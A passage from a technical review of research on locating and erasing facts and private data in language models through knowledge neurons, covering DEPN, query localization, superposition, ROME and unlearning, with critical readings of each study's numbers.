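| Place of work | 58.0 → 140.0 | +141.2% | 138.0 → 151.9 | +10.1% |

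Perplexity rose much more on the erased relation than on the others in all four cases, so the edit was selective. But these figures do not show whether the answers were gone, because perplexity depends on the probabilities of the correct words, not on whether those words rank first. If every correct answer becomes half as likely, perplexity doubles, but an answer whose probability fell from 0.8 to 0.4 may well still be the model's first choice. Perplexity could also double because the edit made a few answers much less likely and left many others unchanged.

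Another reason for doubt is that, for occupations and birthplaces, the edit probably mostly made unlikely answers less likely. If the perplexities refer to the answer word, as seems likely for fill-in-the-blank queries, a value of 2279 means that BERT gave correct occupations a typical probability of about 0.04% before the edit. For birthplaces the figure was 0.07%. BERT predicted citizenship best, and there the typical probability fell only from 3.6% to 2.6%.

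Dai and colleagues did not report how many answers were correct before and after zeroing, which would have settled the matter. They also did not report the effect of zeroing 20 random neurons, although they included such a comparison for updating. They presented both experiments as preliminary case studies.

### DEPN and private data

In *DEPN*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to information that people might want erased. They trained BERT-base on the Enron emails, a public collection of more than 500,000 messages, until it had memorized some of the private details in them. They then tried to remove 20 phone numbers, 20 people's names and 100 randomly chosen sentences.

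A phone number or a name usually has several tokens, so Wu and colleagues adapt the attribution score to cover them all. For each token, they divide the gradient of its probability by that probability, then sum the results over all the tokens and the usual 20 steps. The division makes the score measure relative change, so a neuron that doubles a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.02 scores as much for that token as one that doubles it from 0.4 to 0.8.

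To handle many private texts at once, DEPN computes neuron scores for each text separately. It converts each text's scores into votes for neurons, then selects the neurons with the most votes. The experimenter chooses how many to select; the main test used 200, or about 0.5% of BERT-base's neurons. DEPN then sets the activations of these neurons to zero. Doing this for every input has the same effect as zeroing the neurons' columns.

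Wu and colleagues measured the leakage of phone numbers by "exposure", which depends on how high the model ranks the true number among all the possible ones:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true number)

Each one-point drop in exposure doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. For private sentences, the measure is perplexity, which should be high if the model has forgotten them. The table also includes a model trained with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit what the model can learn from any one example.

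| | Never trained on the emails | Trained on them | Trained, then edited with DEPN | Trained with differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure of phone numbers | 1.58 | 15.74 | 9.78 | 3.12 |
| Perplexity on private sentences | 10.05 | 2.30 | 3.67 | 8.82 |
| Perplexity on held-out emails | 25.23 | 3.07 | 3.11 | 5.43 |

The edit barely reduced the model's general performance and took 2.4% of the time needed to train it on the emails. It made the phone numbers about 60 times harder to guess, but they were still far easier to guess than for a model that had never seen them. If the candidates were all ten million seven-digit numbers, these exposures would put the true number at roughly rank 180 before the edit, 11,000 after it, and 3.3 million in the model without the emails. For the private sentences, the edit closed only 18% of the gap in perplexity. The score for names fell from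 1.21 to 1.15, but it is hard to interpret because the paper's formula cannot give a value above 1.

Other results in the paper make the edit look less precise. Zeroing the same number of random neurons reduced exposure from 15.54 to 12.48, without any rise in perplexity on held-out emails. Zeroing the neurons DEPN selected reduced it to 9.78, so more than half of the reduction did not depend on finding the right neurons. Selecting neurons with Dai and colleagues' original score worked nearly as well as using DEPN's new score, reducing exposure to 10.75.

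The edit also depended on the wording, much as in the worked example. All the phone numbers in this test followed "Contact me at" in the training data.

| Prompt | Exposure before the edit | Fall in exposure |
|---|---|---|
| "Contact me at" | 12.52 | 2.75 |
| "Contact me:" | 12.50 | 2.82 |
| "Call me at" | 12.31 | 0.49 |
| "My phone number is" | 13.41 | 0.45 |
| "You can call me at" | 13.04 | 0.20 |

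Wu and colleagues consider this robust because exposure fell for every prompt. But the three prompts that begin differently recovered the numbers almost as easily as before, and a real attacker would try more than one prompt.

DEPN also worked poorly on large batches, as the paper acknowledges. With 1,000 private items and 2,000 zeroed neurons, exposure fell only from 8.32 to 8.03, while perplexity on held-out emails rose by 24%.

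### What later tests changed

Some of the same researchers soon found a more serious problem. In *Mitigating Privacy Seesaw in Large Language Models*, Wu, Dong and colleagues (2024) applied DEPN to the 22 phone numbers that were easiest to extract from GPT-2. Average exposure for those numbers fell from 22.36 to 12.47. Most of the 27,357 numbers that the model had not clearly memorized also became harder to extract, but 977 became easier. The researchers call this trade-off a "privacy seesaw". The algebra would lead one to expect it, since the edit removes the same vectors for every input and some of those vectors were suppressing other numbers.

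Zeroing more neurons reduced the seesaw but damaged the model. The table shows the results for the 93 phone numbers that GPT-2 had memorized.

| Neurons zeroed | Average exposure | Numbers that became easier to extract | Perplexity on held-out emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.13 | – | 8.83 |
| More than 10 | 15.92 | 36 | 8.75 |
| More than 200 | 14.26 | 20 | 9.61 |
| More than 400 | 11.85 | 6 | 9.87 |
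| More than 2,500 | 8.18 | 0 | 16.74 |

Much of this damage came from the zeroing itself. DEPN's successor, APNEAP, leaves the weights unchanged. It shifts the located neurons' activations at run time, using the average difference in activations between private texts and harmless versions of the same texts. Shifting more than 2,500 neurons reduced exposure to 2.71 and raised perplexity only to 10.20. But this is a form of steering, so anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without it.

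APNEAP did much worse in an outside test. In *PATCH*, Hughes, Duddu and colleagues (2025) trained versions of GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 on documents from the European Court of Human Rights, then let the models write freely and searched the output for names, places and racial descriptions from the training data. APNEAP kept perplexity within one point of the original. But it reduced the share of extracted details that were genuine by only about 10–18%, and the share of all the private details that leaked by about 1–3%. Hughes and colleagues were promoting a rival method, which edits connections between attention heads. Their attack also differed from the one in the 2024 study, which prompted the model with the text preceding each private item. Even so, protecting a list of known items evidently does not guarantee much protection against an attacker who collects whatever the model writes.

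In a small experiment on GPT-2 Small, zeroing neurons usually raised the probability of the correct answer instead of lowering it. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, applied Dai and colleagues' attribution method to the model's last MLP layer and zeroed the 20 top-ranked neurons for each of 20 factual prompts. The probability rose for 17 prompts, and the average increase over all 20 was 8 percentage points. The prompts shared many of these neurons, eight of which ranked in the top 20 for at least 16 prompts. Balogh concludes that these neurons store no facts and mostly push the model toward common words such as "the", so zeroing them makes an answer supplied by the attention layers more likely.

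The result is surprising because a high positive score should mean that a neuron supports the answer. The ranking may have included neurons with large negative scores, or the neurons may behave differently together than alone. The experiment covers one layer of one small model, and Balogh leaves open whether the same is true of BERT.

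## The assumption that a fact sits in a fixed set of neurons

DEPN hardly protected phone numbers when the prompt began differently from the training text. It may have located the wrong neurons, or there may have been no fixed set of neurons to locate. An editor locates neurons with one or a few queries and hopes that the edit will work for every other wording. This requires the model to use the same few neurons for every wording of a fact. Chen and colleagues call this the knowledge localization assumption. They tested it in *Knowledge Localization* and found that it fails for most facts in Llama 3 8B.

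Researchers still rely on this assumption. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes localization as a standard first step in editing knowledge.

### Comparing the neurons of different wordings

Chen and colleagues located neurons separately for each wording of each fact in their ParaRel data. They then measured how far the resulting sets overlapped:

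consistency score = neurons located for two or more wordings ÷ neurons located for at least one wording

Suppose a locating method finds the neurons {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, E, F} for three wordings of the fact about Dublin. Two of the six different neurons, A and B, appear more than once, so the score is 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33. A stricter score that counted only neurons found for all three wordings would be 1 ÷ 6 = 0.17, because only A qualifies. Chen and colleagues chose the looser version because locating methods make mistakes, and one miss should not disqualify a neuron.

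They classed a fact as inconsistent if its score was below 0.1, meaning that more than nine in ten of its neurons were found for only one wording. They repeated the test with three locating methods: Dai and colleagues' method, AMIG, and sequential integrated gradients, which AMIG takes its starting points from.

| Model | Inconsistent by Dai and colleagues' method | By sequential integrated gradients | By AMIG | By all three |
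|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 44% | 46% | 47% | 42% |
| Llama 2 7B | 60% | 61% | 60% | 55% |
| Llama 3 8B | 84% | 85% | 82% | 77% |

Chen and colleagues also tried cutoffs that an algorithm chose to split the scores into two groups as cleanly as possible. With these cutoffs, the figures in the last column were 53%, 70% and 70%. Most facts in both Llama models fail the test either way, but the apparent decline from Llama 2 to Llama 3 depends on the cutoff.

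The facts that passed also scored low. In Llama 3 they averaged between 0.16 and 0.19, depending on the method, so more than four-fifths of the neurons for a typical "consistent" fact were identified for only one wording of it. Chen and colleagues report a highly significant difference between the scores of the two groups, but this adds no evidence because they used the same scores to form the groups.

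The consistency score depends on how many wordings a fact has, which varies between relations in ParaRel. If the locating method picked each candidate neuron at random for one wording in five, the expected score would be about 0.11 with two wordings and about 0.70 with ten. A high score also does not prove that the neurons store the fact, because neurons like those that Balogh found ranking high for most prompts would raise the score of any fact.

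A more serious doubt is that the low scores may come from the locating method rather than the model. All three methods use integrated gradients, so they may make the same errors. Suppose a fact has five fixed neurons, and for each of four wordings the method finds all five plus 45 irrelevant ones, with no irrelevant neuron appearing twice. The score is then 5 ÷ (5 + 4 × 45) = 0.03, which is also the average that Chen and colleagues found for inconsistent facts in Llama 3. Zeroing can rule out this explanation, which the scores alone cannot, because if every set contained the five real neurons, zeroing any one set would affect all the wordings about equally.

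### Zeroing one wording's neurons, then all of them

Chen and colleagues also ran this experiment. For each fact, they zeroed either the neurons located for one wording or the union of the neurons located for all its wordings. Their averages for some of these edits differ between two tables, so the separate measures are safer to rely on.

| Model | Facts | Neurons zeroed | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Perplexity |
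|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Consistent | One wording's | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.93 | +2% |
| GPT-2 | Consistent | Union | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.90 | +12% |
| GPT-2 | Inconsistent | One wording's | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.97 | +6% |
| GPT-2 | Inconsistent | Union | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.70 | +202% |
| Llama 2 7B | Consistent | One wording's | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.79 | +1% |
| Llama 2 7B | Consistent | Union | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.70 | +8% |
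| Llama 2 7B | Inconsistent | One wording's | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.80 | +3% |
| Llama 2 7B | Inconsistent | Union | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.52 | +150% |
| Llama 3 8B | Consistent | One wording's | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | +4% |
| Llama 3 8B | Consistent | Union | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 | +18% |
| Llama 3 8B | Inconsistent | One wording's | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | +5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Inconsistent | Union | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | +105% |

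For inconsistent facts in Llama 3, zeroing one wording's neurons gave a reliability of 0.34 but a generalization of only 0.04, meaning the model still answered 96% of the rewordings. For consistent facts, the two measures were almost equal, at 0.28 and 0.30. Irrelevant neurons in the located sets cannot explain this contrast, because an edit that included the fact's real neurons would have worked on the rewordings too. So at least some of the neurons that matter change with the wording.

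A lack of knowledge before the edit is not a good explanation either. If Llama 3 answered 96% of the rewordings correctly after the edit, it could almost certainly answer nearly all of them before, whereas BERT often answered correctly in some wordings and not in others.

Erasure often failed even for the wording that Chen and colleagues had used to find the neurons. Llama 3 still gave the supposedly erased answer 66% of the time for inconsistent facts and 72% for consistent ones. Llama 2's rates were similar, and even GPT-2, a much smaller model, still gave about half of its original answers. So variation between wordings explains only part of the failure.

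Zeroing the union raised generalization for inconsistent facts in Llama 3 from 0.04 to 0.40, but it also cut locality from 0.90 to 0.50 and more than doubled perplexity. The edit changed half of the answers to unrelated questions while removing only 36–40% of the answers it targeted. In Llama 2, it also affected unrelated answers slightly more than targeted ones. Much of the apparent erasure may therefore be general damage to the model. Results are worse for inconsistent facts partly because their neuron sets hardly overlap, so the union is larger and the edit zeroes more neurons.

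In Llama 3, zeroing the extra neurons raised reliability on the original wording only from 0.34 to 0.36. The remaining support for the fact probably came from attention layers, or from MLP neurons that the locating method did not select for any wording.

Chen and colleagues give no margins of error for this experiment and did not zero random neurons for comparison. For consistent facts in Llama 2, zeroing the union gave a reliability of 0.30 and a generalization of 0.55, which is odd because the union treats all wordings alike. Still, generalization was low for inconsistent facts in all three models, and also when the researchers replaced answers instead of erasing them. Replacing answers in Llama 3 using one wording's neurons gave a generalization of 0.08 for inconsistent facts and 0.29 for consistent ones.

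### Neurons that belong to queries

Chen and colleagues propose replacing the old assumption with "query localization", in which neurons correspond to particular queries instead of facts, and the attention layers select which neurons the model uses for each query. In their illustration, two wordings of a question whose answer is "Beijing" have separate neurons, and the first wording activates only its own.

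To test the first part, they suppressed or amplified five groups of neurons while the model answered a query: the query's own neurons, all the neurons from the other wordings, those that appeared more than once among the other wordings, those common to all of them, and a random group. The query's own neurons had a large effect on the probability of the answer. For inconsistent facts, the other groups had much less effect, especially the neurons common to all the other wordings. The weak effect of these common neurons is nearly inevitable, since inconsistent facts have few or none. The weak effect of all the other wordings' neurons together is better evidence, because that group is large but still leaves out much of what the query depends on.

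The evidence for the second part concerns attention weights, which determine how much each token draws from the others. Chen and colleagues looked for tokens that received a lot of attention and called their positions "knowledge synapses". Suppressing attention there lowered the activations of the query's own neurons and the probability of the answer, but had little effect on random neurons or the neurons for other wordings of the query. Amplifying attention had much less effect on the answer. Chen and colleagues attributed this to saturation, since attention had already selected the right neurons.

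But this result was almost inevitable. MLP layers depend on attention for information about earlier words, so disrupting attention is bound to affect the neurons that respond to those words. The disruption was also broad. The attention weights each token gives to others and itself add up to 1, so a token receives a total of about 1 on average. The cutoff for a knowledge synapse was 0.3, so a token could qualify with only about 30% of the average attention.

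The zeroing results support the idea that the model uses different neurons for different queries. Attention must influence which neurons respond, but the experiment does not show that attention selects between separate copies of a fact.

### Choosing the neurons that vary least

If the neurons change with the wording, an editor can look for the ones that change least. Chen and colleagues do this with a "consistency-aware score", which rewards neurons for high attribution scores and penalizes them for uneven ones:

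consistency-aware score = 0.7 × mean − 0.3 × standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are those of the neuron's attribution scores across all wordings of the fact. The editor then zeroes every neuron whose result is more than 0.3 times the highest result.

Suppose a fact has four wordings. Neuron A has an attribution score of 0.5 on each, while neuron B scores 2 on the first and 0 on the others. Both have a mean of 0.5. A's standard deviation is zero, so its consistency-aware score is 0.35. B's standard deviation is 0.87, which reduces its score to 0.09. If A has the highest score, the cutoff is 0.105, so the editor zeroes A and leaves B. With seven or more wordings, a neuron that contributes to only one of them gets a negative score, however large that contribution is.

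The table gives the results for inconsistent facts.

| Model | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.90 | +10% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.77 | +6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | +9% |

In Llama 3, this selection keeps most of the union's gain in generalization (0.30 instead of 0.40) and raises perplexity by only 9% instead of 105%. But reliability is no better than with the neurons from a single wording, and the model still gives about two-thirds of the answers meant to be erased in the edited wording and 70% in other wordings.

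The idea is also less new than the comparison suggests, because Dai and colleagues' original procedure already kept only neurons that passed a cutoff in most of the wordings. Chen and colleagues left this filter out of both baselines, so their results do not show whether the new score works better than the filter.

Editing many facts is harder than editing one. When Chen and colleagues edited 100 facts in sequence in Llama 3, generalization was 0.41 with the consistency-aware selection and 0.08 with one wording's neurons. But the consistency-aware selection had lower locality, at 0.39 compared with 0.48 for the simpler method, and it raised perplexity by 29%. The results also varied a lot between the five runs. In a later paper, *The Knowledge Microscope*, they used learned features instead of neurons and reported better generalization across rewordings.

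### Several sets of neurons for one fact

Even for a single wording, more than one set of neurons may be able to produce the answer. In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen and colleagues call these "degenerate knowledge neurons", borrowing "degenerate" from biology, where it describes different structures that can do the same job. They illustrate this with a fact that has ten located neurons. Suppressing neurons 1 and 2 alone, or neurons 3, 4 and 5 alone, hardly lowers the probability of the answer, but suppressing all five lowers it a lot.

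Trying every combination to find such sets is impractical because 20 neurons have more than a million subsets, so Chen and colleagues search only for pairs. They first suppress each neuron alone and keep the ones whose suppression makes little difference. Then they suppress these two at a time and record every pair that causes a large fall in probability. With 20 neurons there are at most 190 pairs to test, but the search can miss larger sets. They found such pairs in BERT and GPT-2 as well as in multilingual models, so the pairs are not just a result of learning the same fact in several languages.

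In *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) allow sets of any size. They measure how strongly the located neurons connect to one another and gradually lower the threshold for counting two neurons as connected. They take the clusters that stay the same over a wide range of thresholds as candidates, then discard any that cannot produce the answer with sufficient probability when active.

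In GPT-2, suppressing only some of a fact's clusters lowered the probability of the answer by 9% on average, while suppressing all of them lowered it by 56%. For facts with two clusters, suppressing one lowered it by 8% and suppressing both lowered it by 53%. In the same test, suppressing everything the older method found lowered the probability by less than 1%, so the clusters are better evidence than the older method's pairs. But the researchers kept only clusters that could produce the answer, so the experiment shows that such clusters exist but not how common they are.

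If an editor zeroes one of these sets, the others can still supply the answer. An attribution score that varies one neuron at a time may miss all of them. Zeroing every set should work better, but it may do more damage to other facts. As Chen and colleagues point out, sets that express the same fact can differ in what else they do. One set may also help express a second fact, and another set a third, so deleting both could damage two facts that the editor wanted to keep.

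Llama 3 kept 66% of its answers in the edited wording, even though the edit zeroed all the neurons located for that wording, including any spare sets among them. If spare neurons kept the answers available, the attribution scores must have missed those neurons.

### From one language to another

A user can also reword a question by translating it. Chen and colleagues tested whether neurons located using English or Chinese affect the same fact in the other language. They reused the score from their test of AMIG, where 2 means that the target fact changed, on average, no more than an unrelated fact.

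| Neurons edited | English, m-BERT | English, m-GPT | Chinese, m-BERT | Chinese, m-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One language's, tested in the other | 2.14 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 2.35 |
| Those common to both languages | 2.36 | 2.54 | 7.18 | 8.87 |
| First one language's, then the other's | 3.80 | 4.29 | 4.09 | 3.65 |

Editing one language's neurons had little specific effect on the other language. Editing the neurons common to both helped a lot in Chinese but hardly at all in English, where editing the two languages one after the other worked better.

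In *One Mind, Many Tongues*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024) went on to zero value vectors permanently and test the result in seven languages. They used 7,849 facts covering eight relations and had the language model Claude 3 Opus reword them. Their locating method, MATRICE, subtracts the spread from the mean twice, first across the wordings in each language and then across the languages. The table gives Llama 3's averages over the seven languages.

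| Neurons zeroed | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by MATRICE | 68% | 62% | 10% |
| Chosen by AMIG and common to all languages | 50% | 45% | 9% |
| Random | 41% | 36% | 7% |

With MATRICE, reliability was 62% in English, 62% in Chinese and 81% in Finnish, so the edit removed about as many answers in Chinese as in English, and more in Finnish. This is weak evidence that erasure in English carries over to other languages, because MATRICE locates its neurons with queries in all seven languages, and an editor who works only in English does not have that information.

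The low locality is a bigger problem. Llama 3 kept its original answer to only one in ten unrelated questions, and a model with that much damage would probably lose answers in any language. Cao and colleagues say that working across languages requires a low cutoff, which also selects many neurons that matter for other facts. Editing random neurons achieved a reliability of 41%, so much of the apparent erasure did not depend on finding the right ones. The random edit also changed 93% of unrelated answers but left 59% of the targeted ones in place, which is puzzling because general damage should have affected both about equally. The locality figures may therefore not be comparable with the other two measures.

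Recent studies of unlearning in general, not just zeroing neurons, also suggest that translation can get around an erasure. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026), which covers 174 combinations of language and script, found that fewer than 20% of the routes through other languages were blocked as fully as the original one. In *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026), unlearning in French affected English more than unlearning in English affected French. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that forgetting often spreads between closely related languages but can weaken substantially across scripts.

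Shared internal representations may explain part of this pattern. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) measured how much a model's answers improved when it received a question in one language and answered in another. Unlearning also tended to transfer more between pairs of languages with larger gains (correlation 0.50). If languages share only some of their representations, an edit in one should only partly affect the others.

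### Stable neurons for people and places

The main experiments against fixed neurons come from one research group, and more recent work by other researchers partly supports the assumption. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that represent a person, place or other entity instead of a single fact. For each of 200 well-known entities, they ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They chose the neuron that was most strongly and consistently active at the name, compared with its usual activity on other text.

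In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of these neurons were in the first six layers. Most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron, and the names for Paris in several languages also shared one. The knowledge localization assumption requires this kind of stability.

To see whether the model relied on these neurons, Yona and colleagues multiplied their activations by negative numbers. With a factor of −3, the normalized recall score for facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Trump stayed near 1.0. By similar criteria, 131 of the 200 neurons substantially affected recall about their own entity without destabilizing the model. The researchers also ran the reverse test. They took questions that the model had answered correctly, replaced the entity's name with "X", and switched on the entity's neuron. A correct answer appeared among the model's top five predictions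 63% of the time, compared with 2% when they switched on another entity's neuron.

This does not show that zeroing would be enough. Zeroing a neuron removes its contribution, *av*, whereas a factor of −3 changes it to −3*av*, a change four times as large. Zeroing might therefore fail where the factor of −3 works. The effects were also weaker and less consistent in other model families, including Llama, Mistral and OLMo. An edit to such a neuron would also affect all of the model's knowledge about Obama, including facts the editor wants to keep. Some entities, such as Madrid and Atlético de Madrid, even share a neuron.

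The two sets of results may describe different stages of recall. The neurons that Yona and colleagues found are mostly in the early layers, where the model seems to identify the subject of the text. Those that Cao and colleagues found are more concentrated in the last few layers, closer to the final answer. A model could use the same early neuron to identify Ireland in every wording and still use different later neurons to produce "Dublin". Editing the early neuron might then work across more wordings, but it could also damage the model's other knowledge about Ireland.

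## Whether the located neurons hold the fact, and only that fact

Even if a fact has a fixed set of neurons, erasing it cleanly requires that those neurons do little else and that the place where the fact shows up in the model's activity is also the place to edit. Researchers have found evidence against both assumptions, though some of it comes from edits that work quite differently from zeroing.

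### Neurons that serve several facts

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature gets a direction in the space of activations, and the directions overlap. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three neurons. Three features can have one neuron each, but six features have to share, so their directions cannot all be at right angles.

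Two neurons can hold three capitals in this way. Suppose the neurons' activations are (1, 0) for a query about Ireland, (−0.6, 0.8) for France and (−0.6, −0.8) for Norway. Neuron 1's value vector adds 1 to the score of "Dublin" and −0.6 to the scores of "Paris" and "Oslo". Neuron 2's value vector adds 0.8 to the score of "Paris" and −0.8 to the score of "Oslo". The table gives the scores before and after an editor zeroes neuron 2's column.

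| Query | Dublin, Paris, Oslo before | Dublin, Paris, Oslo after |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of Ireland | **1**, −0.6, −0.6 | **1**, −0.6, −0.6 |
| Capital of France | −0.6, **1**, −0.28 | −0.6, 0.36, 0.36 |
| Capital of Norway | −0.6, −0.28, **1** | −0.6, 0.36, 0.36 |

Zeroing the neuron that contributes most to "Paris" erases Norway's capital as well as France's. That neuron is neuron 2, which contributes 0.64 of the score of "Paris", while neuron 1 contributes 0.36. Zeroing neuron 2 leaves "Paris" and "Oslo" tied on both queries. Zeroing neuron 1 would remove all support for "Dublin" and lower the scores of the other two correct answers by 36%. No choice of columns erases "Paris" and leaves the other two capitals alone.

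A real layer has thousands of neurons, so it can hold a very large number of nearly perpendicular directions, and any two facts may overlap only slightly. But zeroing a column removes an axis of the space, and every fact whose direction has a component along that axis loses that component.

### Removing personal data with learned masks

One way to measure how much a fact shares its neurons with other knowledge is to look for the smallest set of neurons whose removal makes a model forget the fact, then check what else the model loses. *Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) did this with two small GPT-Neo models that could reproduce personal details from the Enron emails and European Court of Human Rights documents.

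Their method gives each neuron a mask, a number that ends up close to 0 (off) or 1 (on), and trains only the masks. It is a version of the Hard Concrete technique that did well in Chang and colleagues' tests. Training alternates between making the model worse at predicting personal details and keeping it good at predicting text in general. A penalty on the number of neurons switched off keeps the set small. The masks also cover units in the attention layers, but the share of units selected was highest in the MLP layers.

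On the court documents, accuracy on personal details fell close to zero only when the masks switched off about 3.5% of the neurons, but accuracy on general information began to fall once they switched off more than 2%. The masks were trained partly to preserve accuracy on general text, so switching off neurons chosen without that goal would probably have done more harm. By comparison, DEPN's main test zeroed about 0.5% of BERT's neurons.

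Chen, Hu and colleagues settled on a compromise between the two goals. The table shows how accurately the models then predicted memorized text.

| Data and model size | Personal details, before → after | General information, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Court documents, 125 million parameters | 31.9% → 18.1% | 59.1% → 50.2% |
| Court documents, 1.3 billion | 63.3% → 20.0% | 80.0% → 74.7% |
| Enron, 125 million | 45.8% → 5.6% | 55.6% → 52.4% |
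| Enron, 1.3 billion | 52.2% → 17.7% | 67.1% → 63.2% |

The models' general ability fell in all four cases, by 3 to 9 percentage points, though the paper describes it as preserved. In the worst case, the smaller model lost 43% of its accuracy on personal details and 15% on other information from the court documents.

The neurons were also more specific to kinds of information than to individual items. Two separate sets of dates shared most of their neurons, while different categories, such as dates and people's names, shared fewer. The paper presents this as evidence of specificity, but it is a problem for erasing one person's details, because neurons used for names in general are also used for names that should stay in the model.

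### Interference between one fact and another

Hu and colleagues worked out how overlap affects a different family of edits, which includes ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) and its successor MEMIT. ROME adds a matrix to W₂ instead of deleting columns. The matrix is chosen to make the activations for one subject, such as "Ireland", produce a new output while changing the outputs for other subjects as little as possible.

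Let k₁ be the list of activations for the edited fact and k₂ the list for some other fact. If the edit changes the layer's output for the first fact by δ, it changes the output for the second by p × δ, where

p = (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₂) ÷ (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

The matrix C records how activations vary together across many facts. When p is 0, the edit does not affect the second fact, and when p is 1, it affects both facts equally. These side effects add up over many edits, which Hu and colleagues give as the reason models become unusable after dozens or hundreds of edits with ROME or MEMIT.

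They calculated p for every pair among 128 subjects, in eleven models from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B, and found overlap in every layer of every model. Most values were close to zero, but a few were very large. Overlap was weaker in larger models, which is encouraging, but stronger in later layers, where Dai and colleagues found most of BERT's knowledge neurons.

The most striking cases are in the first layer, where p for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky was above 0.95 in four models. An edit that made French the native language of one would therefore do the same for the other. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" also overlapped almost completely. Hu and colleagues think such pairs overlap because they are related in meaning, but each pair also ends in the same letters or digits. The first MLP layer comes after only one attention layer, so its input contains little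 information beyond the current token. If the activations came from the last token of each name, as they do in ROME, a near-perfect match would not be surprising.

Overlap between facts is probably a bigger problem for zeroing than for ROME. ROME uses C to keep its change away from directions that other facts use, whereas zeroing removes a neuron's contribution wherever the neuron is active. In the last layer of two Llama 3 models, the angles between facts clustered around 90 degrees after an adjustment based on C, but not in the raw activations, which are what matter for zeroing.

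*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) provides more direct evidence that overlap causes damage. It kept the data and the unlearning algorithms fixed and varied only the model. All three algorithms could make a model forget the target material with less damage to everything else when the model's representations overlapped less.

### Finding a fact and choosing where to edit

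Even knowing exactly where a model expresses a fact might not show an editor what to change. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared where facts were located with where edits worked, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, could complete correctly.

Each fact was located by causal tracing, which measures how well a layer's output can restore an answer the model has lost. In one example, the prompt asks which city the Space Needle is in. Adding noise to the representation of "The Space Needle" cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then copies MLP outputs from the run without noise into the noisy one, usually five neighboring layers at a time, and records how much of the probability comes back.

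Hase and colleagues then used ROME to replace each answer with a false one, repeating the edit at nine layers. The size of the tracing effect at a layer did little to predict how well an edit there worked. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

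ROME nearly always succeeded in this test, with an average score above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. The erasure experiments, in which Hase and colleagues minimized the probability of the correct answer for 489 of the facts, are a better test.

| Method used to erase | Variation explained by layer | By layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 64.3% | 64.6% |
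| Fine-tuning five layers | 69.8% | 70.0% |
| ROME | 85.7% | 85.8% |
| MEMIT | 92.5% | 92.5% |

With fine-tuning, at least 30% of the variation remained unexplained, and tracing accounted for almost none of it. In a separate check, locating facts by setting MLP outputs to zero instead of by tracing did not predict the success of ROME's replacement edits either.

ROME can change a fact by editing a layer that had little to do with the original fact. One suggested explanation is that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to. The running state is a sum of the layers' outputs, so an edit in one layer can add a vector that outweighs what the other layers contribute.

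Zeroing a column can only remove a contribution, so location must matter more for zeroing than for ROME. Dai and colleagues' comparisons with other neurons also suggest this. Hase and colleagues also studied whole layers, not individual neurons. Their result does more to weaken the common argument that a successful edit proves the fact was stored where the editor made the change, since the same edit might have worked somewhere else.

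### The same test for unlearning

Unlearning usually means fine-tuning a model until it stops giving certain answers. Some methods update only the weights that seem to hold the unwanted knowledge. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested this approach with value vectors, the units that column zeroing deletes. They tried to make Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B forget a tenth of TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors.

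In their first experiment, they updated 10% of each model's value vectors, chosen either by one of three locating methods or at random. They scored each choice by how well the model kept other knowledge as it forgot the target. The random choice scored highest in both models, narrowly in Llama (0.529, compared with 0.525 for the best locating method) and more clearly in OLMo (0.582, compared with 0.542).

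The locating methods might have picked the wrong vectors. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues planted the knowledge themselves, much as Chang and colleagues had done. They took a model trained on 90% of the questions and taught it the remaining 10% by training a random 10% of its value vectors. Then they tried to remove that knowledge by updating either the same vectors or an equal number of others. Across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures, none of the 16 differences between the two approaches was statistically significant, and most were tiny.

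Fine-tuning can add information as well as delete it, so it can train vectors elsewhere to cancel the planted ones, which then stay in the model. Lee and colleagues judged success by the model's answers and output probabilities, which would not reveal this. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) looked for such leftovers. They planted the personal details of invented people in chosen weights of two OLMo models, keeping the details to be forgotten in different weights from the details to be retained.

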